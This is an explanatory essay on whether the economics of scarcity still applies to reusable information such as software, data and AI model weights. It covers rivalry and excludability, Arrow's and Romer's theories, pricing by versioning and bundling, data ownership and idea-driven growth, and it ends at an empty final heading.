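# Does the economics of scarcity still apply when the main productive asset is reusable information?

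## What scarcity means and why information is an unusual good

Economists use "information" broadly, to mean any idea, fact or expression that one person has and another might value, such as a formula, a novel, a bridge design or a computer program. A trained AI model also counts, since it is a file of numbers. Any number of people can use information at once without using it up. Economists developed standard price theory around goods such as bread, coal and hours of work, where one person's use leaves less for the next. As more production comes to depend on information, people have asked whether the older theory still applies. They often misunderstand each other, partly because "scarcity" has a narrower meaning in economics than in ordinary speech.

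### Scarcity as opportunity cost

In economics, a thing is scarce when having more of it means giving up some of something else. The best alternative given up is its opportunity cost. A thing can be rare without being scarce. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) explains that good eggs are scarce because there are too few for the people who want them, while bad eggs may be rarer but are not scarce because nobody wants them. Air is the textbook example of a good that people want but that is not scarce. Robbins's opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Economics*, calls it a "free" good because breathing a cubic foot of it normally requires nobody to give anything up.

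For Robbins, scarcity in the full sense requires several wants, limited means of meeting them, and means that have more than one use. Manna from heaven may have been in short supply, but if people could neither trade it nor save it for later, they had no decision to make about it. Time always meets these conditions, because even a person with unlimited goods would have to choose how to spend the twenty-four hours in a day. Robbins wrote that the economic problem would "have ceased to exist" only in a world where every good was free. His definition of economics as the study of choice under scarcity became standard over the next thirty years, though Buechner (2014), in *A comment on scarcity*, quotes the verdict that it did so without serious argument in its favour.

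A price of zero does not prove that a good is free in this sense. A supermarket that hands out cheese samples has still used milk and labour that could have gone elsewhere. A news site that charges readers nothing still employs reporters, and pays them by selling readers' attention to advertisers. A good can also have a price without being scarce. Drivers may pay a toll to cross an empty bridge, even though one more car takes nothing from any other driver. Whether something is scarce depends on what anybody gives up when one more person uses it.

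### Rivalry and excludability

The empty bridge shows why economists sort goods by two separate properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable to the degree that its owner can keep others from using it, by law, secrecy or technology.

The formal treatment of rivalry comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1954 in a paper that, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes, ran to two and a half pages. For an ordinary good such as bread, the total X is the sum of what each person eats:

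X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

For what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, each person's consumption equals the whole:

X = xᵢ for every person i

Ten loaves give ten people one loaf each. Ten hours of radio give every listener ten hours.

Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, started from excludability. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces his argument with Samuelson through their papers and letters. In 1959 Musgrave still held that markets fail when sellers cannot exclude people who do not pay. He pointed out that a circus audience shares one performance, yet the circus sells tickets without difficulty. Samuelson replied that the test should be whether excluding one person leaves more for somebody else, not whether exclusion is possible. A toll collector could turn drivers away from an uncrowded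 road, for example, but this would not leave more for other drivers. By 1969 Musgrave had accepted the point and treated excludability and rivalry (whether one person's use leaves less for others) as independent properties. The now familiar two-by-two table of these properties appeared in the textbook that he and Peggy Musgrave published in 1973. The examples below come from Musgrave, Samuelson or that textbook.

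| | Owner can exclude non-payers | Owner cannot exclude non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A loaf of bread | Orchard nectar, open to every neighbour's bees |
| **Non-rival** | An uncrowded bridge with a toll gate | Street lights |

Information is non-rival, so it belongs in the bottom row, but its column depends on whether people can be excluded from using it. A recipe printed in a newspaper belongs with the street lights, and the same recipe locked in a company safe belongs with the toll bridge. A broadcaster that scrambles its signal moves its programmes from the right-hand column to the left, but they stay in the bottom row because a paying viewer still takes nothing from other viewers. Technology and law can therefore make information excludable without making it rival, and Samuelson's question about the toll collector applies to every paywall.

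Excludability and rivalry both come in degrees. The blog post *The Continua of Excludability and Rivalry* points out that the more a software company spends on security, the more non-payers it will stop. Rivalry can also rise with use, as it does on a bridge that gets crowded. Musgrave modelled the mixed cases mathematically. If two neighbours each pay to clean the same river, the first neighbour's benefit depends on Yₐ + γYᵦ, where Yₐ and Yᵦ are the amounts of cleaning that the first and second neighbours pay for. If γ is 0, the second neighbour's cleaning does nothing for the first and the good is private. If γ is 1, it benefits the first as much as their own does.

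### Rents and factor shares

An owner who can exclude others from an asset can charge them to use it, and the resulting income is often economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep the asset in its present use. If a singer earns $90,000 a year performing but would keep performing for anything above the $40,000 she could earn teaching, then $50,000 of her income is rent.

Scarcity rent arises when the supply of an asset cannot expand to meet demand. If a town has ten central plots, each worth $1,000 a year as pasture, and fifteen shopkeepers would each pay up to $20,000 a year for one, competition drives the rent to $20,000. Nobody can make an eleventh plot, so the $19,000 above the pasture value is scarcity rent.

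The owner of a popular program may also collect a large rent, but for a different reason. Supply could expand at almost no cost, but the owner's legal right to refuse copies keeps the price up. The size of the rent depends on when one measures it. Suppose a programmer spends $45,000 worth of time writing a program and sells 1,000 licences at $50, with negligible selling costs. Once the program exists, it would keep working even if nobody paid, so the whole $50,000 looks like rent. But before starting, the programmer needed to expect at least $45,000, and by that measure only $5,000 is surplus. Much of the disagreement over patents and copyright depends on which of these sums people have in mind.

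A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to one input, such as labour, capital or land. If an economy earns $100 and pays $60 in wages, $30 to owners of capital and $10 to landowners, labour's share is 60%. If total income then doubles to $200 while wages rise to $100, workers earn two-thirds more, but labour's share drops to 50%. Pay and labour's share can each fall without the other falling.

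### Four costs that people confuse

The claim that information "costs nothing" is usually true of only one of its costs. *Information Economics*, a primer in a US National Research Council report on digital copyright, distinguishes three. The first-copy cost is the one-time cost of producing the information, which stays the same however many people use it. The distribution cost is the cost of getting further copies to users, which is often well below one cent over the internet. Consumption costs are what users spend to use the information, for instance on a computer or a trip to the theatre. The primer adds that electronic distribution usually raises consumption costs even as it lowers distribution costs. For example, reading a newspaper online requires a computer and an internet connection, while readers of the paper edition only have to throw it away afterwards.

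AI makes a fourth cost prominent, the cost of checking whether the result is right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this cost alongside the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking can rise, because errors may take a long time to show and the experts who can spot them are expensive. A chatbot's user can usually judge an answer at a glance, but an AI agent's work on a long project is much harder to audit. In this model, firms still use AI despite the bottleneck, but they are under pressure to skip the check and let hidden risks build up.

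| | Recipe | Computer program | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First copy** | A cook's trials and failures | Programmers' time | Training: chips, electricity, data and researchers |
| **Further copies** | A sheet of paper or a message | A download | Transfer and storage of a large file |
| **Use** | Ingredients, an oven and an hour's work, every time | A computer, some electricity, time to learn it | Chips and electricity for every request, plus fitting the model to the task |
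| **Checking** | Tasting the dish | Testing each version | Judging the outputs, often one by one |

Checking works differently for ordinary programs and AI models, which the bottom row does not show. Testers can check one version of a program and share their findings with every user, so much of the checking is a first-copy cost. An AI model produces a new answer to each request, and a good answer yesterday is only weak evidence that today's will be good. If a model drafts a contract for fifty cents and a lawyer charges $300 to review it, making the draft even cheaper would hardly change the cost of a contract that someone can rely on.

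### Why a model can be non-rival and its services rival

Training produces a set of model weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. Copying them for a second firm leaves the first firm's copy unchanged, so the weights are non-rival, like a recipe. But each request to run the model, which engineers call inference, uses electricity and occupies chips and memory that others cannot use at the same time. If a machine can answer 100 requests a minute and one customer sends 70, only 30 are left for everyone else, and making more copies of the weights would not raise that limit.

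Writers on AI sometimes conflate a model's weights with the service of running it. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), a developer can often serve millions of users at minimal additional cost once training is over, free of the physical capacity limits that constrain ordinary machinery. This fits the weights much better than the service. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) distinguishes them more accurately by treating training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a marginal cost, which recurs with each further unit supplied. Providers accordingly bill by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes.

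In a thought experiment from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the computing power used for training levels off at roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, while the amount used for running models, or inference, rises a hundredfold. A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference, which would be by far the larger sum at the scale of a leading provider. Lawful users of free models also avoid the training cost but have to pay for inference. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a company that adapts Qwen3-32B, whose weights the Chinese firm Alibaba gives away, and then pays Alibaba's cloud service to run it.

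Inference is less rival at some hours than at others. A half-idle data centre at night is like the uncrowded bridge, except that serving another user takes electricity. But its chips could nearly always be used for something else. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the wider economy by the research group Epoch AI, includes the choice every developer faces between using computing power to train a larger model and using it to run more copies of an existing one. Computing power used for one is unavailable for the other, which is scarcity in Robbins's sense.

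### Three questions in one

Whether the economics of scarcity still applies is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

Non-rivalry removes the opportunity cost of one more copy of information, but not the costs of producing the first copy, using the information and checking it. These costs may be large or small. Whether scarcity disappears depends on how far each can fall and on whether people still want things that nobody can copy.

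*Do market prices still guide production well?* The price of bread limits it to people who value it at more than it costs to bake, and also pays the baker. A single price can't do both for information. *Bundling Information Goods*, by Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson, explains that a price near zero would give access to everyone who values a copy above its cost, but would bring in nothing to pay for development. A higher price pays the developer but turns some of those people away. The market for programs could therefore have a serious fault even if the market for chips worked perfectly.

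Who receives the income depends on who can exclude others from the information and who owns the rival inputs needed to use it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) stresses that people without market power struggle to get paid for information that others value, while firms with market power can profit from the same information. An economy could grow much richer, with sensible prices throughout, and most of the gain could still go to a few owners.

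Writers give three broad answers. Some, among them Jeremy Rifkin and Paul Mason, hold that scarcity is ending, at least for goods that cost almost nothing to copy. Others hold that it moves elsewhere, so that when knowledge work becomes cheap, something else sets the limit, such as chips, land, reliable checking, or whatever the economist Alex Imas and others expect people to want next. A third group holds that law and ownership maintain scarcity where technology has removed it. Robbins gave an example in 1932. If copyright were perpetual and Shakespeare's heirs still held it, the law would "make the use of the plays scarce in relation to the demand", even though one person's reading of *Hamlet* leaves no less of it for anyone else.

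## Price theory: how information can be paid for when copies cost nothing

Suppose a program costs $10 million to write and nothing to copy. A million people could use it, and its value to them ranges evenly from $0 to $40. If they all had copies, the program would be worth $20 million to them in total. A seller who has to pick one price does best at $20. Half of the users buy, and the revenue of $10 million just covers the cost of writing the program. Buyers value it at $30 on average, so together they get a consumer surplus of $5 million, the difference between what the program is worth to them and what they pay. The other half would have valued it at $10 on average, so $5 million of value is lost, even though giving them copies would have taken nothing from anyone. The seller can't avoid this loss by charging less, because at any other price revenue would fall short of $10 million and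 nobody would write the program.

### Arrow's dilemma

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes this conflict between access and payment in general terms: the efficient price of existing information covers only the cost of transmitting it, which leaves nothing for the inventor. Inventors in a market economy therefore rely on patents or secrecy for income. Arrow pointed out that the better this arrangement works for inventors, the more it leaves their information underused.

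Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A cook who reads a secret recipe before deciding whether to buy it already has the recipe. Software sellers get around this with free trials, because they can make a program stop working after a month, but a seller can't take back a recipe the cook remembers. Arrow noted that the problem would disappear if sellers kept enforceable rights over how people use the information. Without such rights, buyers may go by the average value of similar information in the past, and so buy some information that isn't worth the price and pass up some that is.

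Patent law can only partly supply property rights in information. Arrow gave the example of elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay whoever ran the tests. So should a second inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals, and anyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. No patent office could keep track of all these debts, so actual patents cover much less. Charging for every use would also slow research, since earlier information is its main input apart from the inventor's talent. Arrow expected private firms to underinvest most in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers.

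He also doubted that prices could coordinate research as they coordinate ordinary production. A farmer can decide how much wheat to sow using the price of wheat, but a research team choosing its next experiment needs to know what the other teams have found, which it can't learn from prices.

### Why competition leaves nothing for knowledge

Arrow's argument leaves open whether inventors might still earn something from their inventions under competition, even if less than would be ideal. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer showed that they earn nothing under textbook competition, where firms take prices as given.

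Romer divides the inputs to production into rival ones, X, such as factories and workers, and non-rival knowledge, A, such as a design. Output is F(A, X). In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design again. Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, and the same goes for any other multiple λ:

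F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. When output rises in exact proportion to X, these payments use up the whole output. (Differentiating the equation above with respect to λ, and then setting λ to 1, gives this result.)

X · ∂F/∂X = F(A, X)

If the drives sell at marginal cost, then, revenue covers the workers' wages and the interest on the factory, and there is nothing left for the engineers. Yet their work is productive. With 20,000 hours they could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same factory to build. Knowledge has a marginal product too, and paying for it on the same terms would push the total bill above what the firm produces:

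F(A, X) < A · ∂F/∂A + X · ∂F/∂X

Earlier theorists of growth avoided the difficulty by assuming that nobody had to be paid for knowledge. Robert Solow treated it as a free input from outside the economy, Karl Shell had the government provide it, and Arrow, in another paper of 1962, made it a side effect of producing other things. Romer wanted to account for firms that do research to make money, so he dropped the assumption that firms take prices as given. Each firm in his model has its own design and sells the resulting good for more than its marginal cost. Anyone can enter by paying for a new design, so the mark-ups only repay the research, and firms earn zero profit in present value.

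A price far above marginal cost is therefore poor evidence of a large profit. The seller of the $10 million program charges $20 for a copy that costs nothing to supply, yet only breaks even.

### When the first copy gets cheap

Suppose AI tools now cut the cost of writing the program from $10 million to $100,000. A lone seller would still charge $20, because the cost of writing doesn't depend on how many copies are sold. The seller would make $9.9 million. Copyright stops other people from copying the code, but they can still write their own program for the same job, which now costs them only $100,000 too.

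If users see no difference between two programs, either seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less. A price of about ten cents would cover the cost of one program. But the price may fall further, because both sellers have already spent their $100,000 and any sale brings in something. Both then lose money. A rival who foresees this may stay out and leave the original seller with the profit, so low entry costs don't guarantee low prices when products are identical.

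More often, users see some difference between programs, and each seller has customers who prefer its version. New programs then appear until a typical one only just covers its cost. If the price stays at $20 and total demand doesn't change, the market's $10 million of revenue can support a hundred programs that cost $100,000 each. Writing them takes all the revenue the single program used to earn, and half of the potential users still go without. If competition lowers the price to $4, 900,000 people buy, the revenue supports 36 programs, and the value lost because some users go without falls from $5 million to $200,000. The single seller's $9.9 million profit disappears in both cases, but how much of it reaches users depends on whether the new sellers compete on price or only divide up the market.

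The profit lasts only if something besides the cost of writing keeps rivals out, such as a patent on a key feature or a large group of users who need to exchange files. Even then, the next best alternative limits the price. In Arrow's model of a cost-saving invention, manufacturers can make a product for c with the old method and for c′ with the new one. The inventor can't charge them a royalty above c − c′, because they would go back to the old method.

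The same model implies a drawback to strong protection. A monopolist that invents something better gains only the increase over the profit it already earns, whereas an inventor who licenses a competitive industry has no existing profit to lose. Arrow concluded that the monopolist always has the weaker incentive to invent, provided that both are equally able to collect the returns from their inventions.

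### Charging some people less

Patents and copyright let a seller charge $20 for a program, but someone who would pay only $15 goes without it. If the seller knew what the program was worth to each user, it could charge each of them that amount. Everyone would get a copy, and the seller would collect the program's full value of $20 million. Sellers seldom know what each user would pay, so they look for ways to make customers reveal it.

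One way to charge for information is to sell several versions at different prices. Varian (1997) analysed this strategy in *Versioning Information Goods*, and he and Carl Shapiro later covered it for business readers in *Information Rules*. The cheap version is often the expensive one with something disabled. IBM sold a version of one of its laser printers that was identical to the standard model except for a chip that slowed it down. The student edition of the mathematics program Mathematica at one time switched off the part of the computer that speeds up calculation. Varian also quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railway companies that left third-class carriages without a roof. A roof would have cost little, but passengers who could afford second class might then have travelled third.

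Versioning doesn't always pay. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?*, a research note in *Management Science*, gives a test for products whose cost per copy doesn't depend on quality. The lower version, sold alone, should be able to reach a larger share of the market than the full version sold alone. In the example, a version half as useful to everyone fails this test, since it would sell for $10 to the same half of the users. Suppose the seller instead removes features that only heavy users want. The trimmed program keeps its full value for anyone who values the original at $10 or less, and is worth $10 to everyone else, so it could reach 750,000 people on its own. The seller then does best by charging $25 for the full version and $10 for the trimmed one, which sells 375,000 copies of each.

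Bundling does the opposite and sells many products at one price. *Bundling Information Goods* explains why this can be so profitable. People vary widely in what they would pay for one program, but if their tastes for different programs are unrelated, the differences largely cancel out over a hundred programs. For a hundred programs like the one in the example, most people's total would be close to $2,000, and about 96% of people would pay $1,800 for the bundle.

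| Selling method | Seller's revenue | Consumer surplus | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $20 | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Two versions, at $25 and $10 | $13.1 million | $2.8 million | $4.1 million |
| Bundle of 100 programs at $1,800, per program | $17.3 million | $2.0 million | $0.7 million |

The bundle nearly eliminates the waste, but the seller's profit rises by more than the total gain, leaving users with less than half of their former surplus. Bakos and Brynjolfsson prove that as a bundle grows, value lost and consumer surplus per product both approach zero. Versioning brings in 250,000 people who would have bought nothing, but others settle for a worse program than the one they would have bought at $20. Varian shows more generally that versioning always adds to total value if the seller would otherwise have served only the high end of the market,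 but can reduce total value if everyone would have bought anyway.

Large bundles also depend on copies being cheap, because the seller has to supply people with things they hardly want. With valuations like those in the example, bundling stops paying once each copy costs about $16.50. If only one person in a hundred had any use for a given program, the limit would be about 16 cents. These limits matter for AI services because every request uses chips and electricity.

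### Taxes, prizes and volunteers

A government could instead pay the $10 million out of taxes and give the program away. Users would get the full $20 million of value, for a net gain of $10 million, compared with $5 million under the single price. Taxes also do some damage, since people may work or invest less to avoid them. In this example, public funding still produces the larger net gain as long as that damage is below 50 cents per dollar raised.

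Arrow thought that an ideal allocation would require the government, or some other body that doesn't answer to profit and loss, to finance research. Universities, governments and private individuals, rather than industry, already did most basic research. But he saw that such a body would struggle to decide how much to spend. A ministry that gives programs away can't learn from revenue, as a seller can, whether users value a program at $10 million or more. If half of the programs it paid for proved worthless, it would spend $20 million for every $20 million of value, with no net gain.

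The ministry also has to choose how to pay. If it reimburses contractors' costs, they have little reason to economise, though Arrow thought the hope of another contract would restrain them somewhat. A prize for success gives them a stronger reason, but leaves them with the risk of failure. Spulber, in *Prices versus Prizes*, objects to government prizes altogether. He expects the taxes and lobbying to do more harm than market prices, and administration to cost "many times market transaction costs". For the program in the example, he would be right only if a $10 million prize caused more than $5 million of such losses. A badly run scheme might cause that much, but this is a judgement about governments and doesn't follow from the economics of copying.

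Some people produce information without being paid. *Coase's Penguin*, a 2002 article by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler on projects such as the free operating system Linux, argues that volunteers can do without wages or managers when a job divides into small, independent pieces that are easy to put together. If the $10 million program takes 100,000 hours of work, 10,000 volunteers could write it in ten hours each. Those hours still have an opportunity cost, which the volunteers bear because they enjoy the work, want the reputation or need the program. A clinical trial is much harder to run this way, because it needs expensive equipment and can't be divided into spare-time tasks.

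In *Market Structure and Property Rights in Open Source Industries*, the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine say that almost every emerging industry has developed openly, as open-source software has. They also think that open development can be profitable.

### Selling the first copies

Arrow and Romer both assume that everyone can get copies at almost no cost. Boldrin and Levine (2005), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, point out that copying takes time. At first there is only one copy, which is valuable to anyone who wants to make more. Its creator can sell it for the total that all later copies will earn, and then compete with the buyers on equal terms. Under this arrangement, creators would keep the right to make the first sale but lose the right to control what buyers do with their copies.

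In the simplest version of the model, each copy turns into β copies every period, even while people are using it, so there are βᵗ copies after t periods. The price of the first copy is

q₀ = Σ (βδ)ᵗ u′(βᵗ), summed over all periods t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here u′(βᵗ) is what one more copy is worth to users in period t, and δ, which is below 1, discounts later income. The creator produces the first copy if q₀ is at least its cost, C.

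Whether the price of the first copy covers the cost of creating the program depends on that cost and on how fast copies multiply. Suppose the program in the example stays useful for 40 months, and the keenest user would pay $1 a month for it. If the number of copies grows tenfold each month, there will be a million after six months and the price will be zero. Before then, ignoring interest, users will have paid about $101,000. A creator who sold the first copy for that sum could just cover a cost of $100,000, but would fall far short of $10 million. If the number of copies only doubles each month, the first copy is worth about $682,000.

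Faster copying hurts the creator here because demand runs out at a million users. Boldrin and Levine stress that this needn't happen. The price is low only because there are many copies, so total revenue may still be large. If each fall in price increases sales by a larger proportion, revenue rises, and the first copy becomes more valuable as copying speeds up. They add that technology that speeds up copying also tends to make the first copy cheaper to produce. They cite estimates that the cost of a sound studio fell from $50,000 to $1,000 between 1992 and 2002, while piracy reduced the music industry's revenue by less than 20%.

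*Was Napster Right?* (Clement 2002) collects other economists' reactions to an earlier version of the paper. Benjamin Klein called the assumption about demand arbitrary and asked why, if it held for music, record companies didn't price CDs as low as possible. Boldrin and Levine answer in the 2005 paper that real copying has a cost and a limited speed, so a monopolist's prices don't settle whether the assumption holds. Romer objected that the right of first sale would be "an empty promise" for a drug company, because a generic manufacturer could buy one pill, analyse it and start production. Boldrin replied that imitators need time and money, and that part of the high cost of drug research comes from the salaries monopolists can afford to pay.

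Boldrin and Levine's model doesn't contradict Romer's mathematics. Early copies are rival inputs in short supply, and the creator earns the competitive return on the first one. The disagreement is about how big that return will be. Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate in economics, told Clement that the theory was worked out correctly and that "the issue is where it applies and where it doesn't". He thought the theory fit music best and doubted that it would work for drugs, which cost millions to develop. Boldrin and Levine concede that some first copies may cost more than competitive sales can cover. On that view, the case for giving creators a monopoly weakens as AI lowers the cost of the first copy.

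### Does zero marginal cost undermine markets?

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin draws a much stronger conclusion. In *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism* (2014), he argues that competition is bringing marginal costs so low that many goods are becoming nearly free and "no longer subject to market forces". Music and newspapers were the first to be affected. He expects the Internet of Things, a network of sensors in buildings, vehicles and factories, to do the same to much of economic life within two decades. Fortune's *Is capitalism driving itself out of business* (2014) quotes a passage from his book in which he says corporate profits are already "beginning to dry up". The British journalist Paul Mason starts from a similar premise in *PostCapitalism* (2015), but puts more weight on power. He argues that information could be free and abundant, and that monopolies, banks and governments are struggling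 to keep control of it.

Zero marginal cost doesn't by itself eliminate profits. The program in the example always costs nothing to copy. If the first copy costs $10 million, the seller breaks even. If it costs $100,000, the seller makes either $9.9 million or nothing, depending on who else enters the market. Where the price does fall to zero, somebody still has to pay for the next program. Mason's argument allows for owners who keep prices up, but breaking up their monopolies wouldn't raise the $10 million to develop a program. To cover that cost, he would turn to cooperative and non-profit production, with some state support, and a basic income for everyone.

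Several of Rifkin's examples are rival goods. Only one party at a time can drive a shared car, a 3D printer uses plastic and machine time, and somebody has to build and install the solar panels. Techdirt's *Is The Zero Marginal Cost Society The End Of Capitalism* objects that the most successful businesses in his "collaborative" economy are ordinary capitalist companies.

Rifkin's figures on non-profit organisations don't show markets retreating very fast either. Non-profits accounted for 5.5% of US output in 2012, and their revenue had grown by 41% over the decade to 2010, against 16.4% for the whole economy. If they kept outgrowing the economy at that rate, their share of output would take more than a century to reach half. Rifkin also reports that non-profits in 34 countries got about half of their revenue from fees, so many of them sell what they produce. He concedes that capitalism will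 probably survive far into the future as a "powerful niche player".

The economists Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers had made a more moderate claim in *The New Economy* in 2001. They accepted that more and more goods would have high fixed costs and very low marginal costs, and expected markets to behave differently as a result. In the older "Smithian" economy, rising demand pushes up prices, so producers make more and buyers want less. In the "Schumpeterian" economy, rising demand spreads the fixed cost over more customers, so prices can fall and demand can rise further. A firm that sells twice as much as its rival has little more than half the cost per copy. Large markets therefore become more valuable, and so do policies that enlarge them, such as lower trade barriers.

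DeLong and Summers expected a few firms to use this advantage to earn very high profits. They thought the internet would reduce most firms' profits by making it easy to compare prices and cheap to distribute a competing product. Microsoft's Internet Explorer dominated the market for web browsers but earned no profit, since any attempt to charge for it would have invited rivals. DeLong and Summers compared such products to water, which is cheap although nobody can live without it. They attributed the high price of diamonds to the greater ease of keeping market power in the diamond business, rather than to scarcity, which is economists' usual explanation. Their account fits the example of the $100,000 program better than Rifkin's does. When both the first copy and later copies are cheap to make, most sellers lose their profits, but those with some other protection can still do very well.

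### Who should own data?

The question of payment is different for data, because people often produce it without trying to. A car records its journeys whether or not anyone plans to sell the records. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) ask who should own such information, given that any number of firms could use it at once. They define an idea as a set of instructions for making something, such as the software that drives a car, and data as an input that helps produce the idea.

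The working paper, Jones and Tonetti (2019), includes a simple model of the gain from sharing. Firm i employs Lᵢ workers and has useful data Dᵢ, and produces

Yᵢ = Dᵢ^η Lᵢ

where η measures how much data matters. Every unit sold generates new data, so that with N firms of equal size

Dᵢ = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] Yᵢ

Here x is the share of its own data that a firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it gets, and α is the importance of its own data relative to theirs. Suppose ten firms make self-driving cars, α is one half, and each firm uses all of its own data. The bracket then rises from 0.5 if they share nothing to 5.5 if they share everything, eleven times as much. With η at 0.1, each firm would produce about 30% more with the same workers.

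Firms that own the data may still refuse to sell it. A carmaker that sells its driving records gets paid once, but also helps rivals build a car that may put it out of business. In the full model, firms hoard data for this reason, and may also use more of their customers' data than the customers would like. Consumers have no market position to defend, so if they own the data, they can sell it to every firm that will pay and hold back whatever they most want to keep private. For a broad range of numerical assumptions, this brings consumption and welfare close to the best possible. A ban on selling data protects privacy but may do more harm than good, because each firm can then use only its own data.

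The result depends on the assumption that bargaining can't correct a poor initial choice of owner. If it could, a firm would buy the exclusive right to a consumer's data whenever exclusivity was worth more than wide use, and it wouldn't matter who owned the data initially. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that consumers can't commit to selling to only one firm. They defend this assumption by pointing to the many companies that have broken their own promises about data.

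According to a critique from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, many firms can use the same data but are unlikely to gain much from it. Carmakers, for example, may record journeys so differently that one firm's records are useless to another. In the model, this amounts to setting α to 1, which removes the gain from sharing. The critique cites a survey in which engineers and executives considered how they might use data exported from Facebook to build a competitor. The survey concluded that the data was not enough to reproduce Facebook and was too specific to Facebook to be useful for much else. Similarly, when the casino company Caesars Entertainment went bankrupt, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but it was unclear what the programme would be worth to another company.

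More data may also bring smaller gains. Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp treat data as a way to reduce forecast errors, which cannot fall below zero. Jones and Tonetti suspect that their main results would survive such a limit. Research they cite on Amazon's sales forecasts lends some support to both objections. Forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, so halving the error that more data can reduce would take four times as much data. Adding more products from the same category hardly helped.

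## Growth theory: what limits an economy built on reusable knowledge

More data on one product may bring smaller and smaller gains, but an idea becomes more valuable as the economy grows, because more people can use it. Economists use this property to explain why living standards can keep rising. In their theories, the effort needed to find new ideas stays scarce, and so do the tasks that new ideas haven't yet made easier.

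### Increasing returns from ideas

Romer's disk-drive firm can make twice as many drives from the same design by adding a second factory and workforce. If it also doubles the engineering hours spent on the design, each drive holds 30 megabytes instead of 20, so doubling all the inputs triples the total storage produced.

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. For knowledge A, rival inputs X and any multiple λ above 1,

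F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

Average income therefore depends on the number of machines per person, but on the total stock of ideas. If the number of farmers doubles and the number of tractors doesn't, each farmer gets half as much time with a tractor, but all of them still know how to rotate crops. If crowding on land and other fixed resources doesn't cancel the gain, a larger population can even make everyone richer, because more people look for ideas and each idea benefits more people.

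### Why growth takes more and more researchers

In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate for ever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that it fails almost everywhere. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

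In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate the number of researchers in the whole US economy by dividing spending on research, software, films and similar products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. On this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Productivity growth fell by a little under half over the same period, so productivity growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double roughly every 14 years to keep growth steady.

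National figures could be misleading here because, if the economy keeps adding product lines, the total number of researchers can rise while the number working on each line, and what they achieve, stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research productivity within individual lines. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the firms in their sample, by around 10% a year on average, though they trust the company data less.

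These results depend on measuring ideas in percentages. Suppose ten plant breeders add one bushel an acre to the yield of corn every year. That is 2% growth when the yield is 50 bushels but only 1% when it reaches 100, so by this measure their research productivity has halved, even though they add as much corn each year as before. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite the intense argument over them.

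### Research effort that can be copied

The number of human researchers can't rise quickly, because each takes two decades or more to raise and train. An AI model that did the same work would remove this limit, but the supply of chips would set another. If each AI researcher needs ten chips, a laboratory with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 AI researchers at once. To double that number, it would have to buy another 100,000 chips or find a way for each AI researcher to do the same work with five. A more efficient method is itself an idea, so every AI researcher could use it at the same time.

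AI researchers would also strengthen the link from income back to research. A richer country doesn't automatically have more people, but it can buy more chips. The chips run more researchers, whose ideas raise income again. Whether this loop makes growth speed up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an equation based on the estimates by Bloom and colleagues:

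growth rate of ideas = q × R ÷ Q³

Here Q is the stock of ideas, R is the resources spent on research and q is a constant. When the stock of ideas doubles, each further percentage point of growth requires eight times the research resources. If a country spends a fixed share of its output on research, the loop speeds up growth only when doubling the stock of ideas raises output more than eightfold. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the stock takes about 70 years to double at the pace the model assumes for 2020.

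Research also has bottlenecks. Charles Jones, who co-wrote both papers, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may well take over those decisions, since models can propose hypotheses too, but experiments would still take time. If a biologist spends six months thinking and then six months growing cells, instant thinking would only halve the length of the project.

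### Weak links

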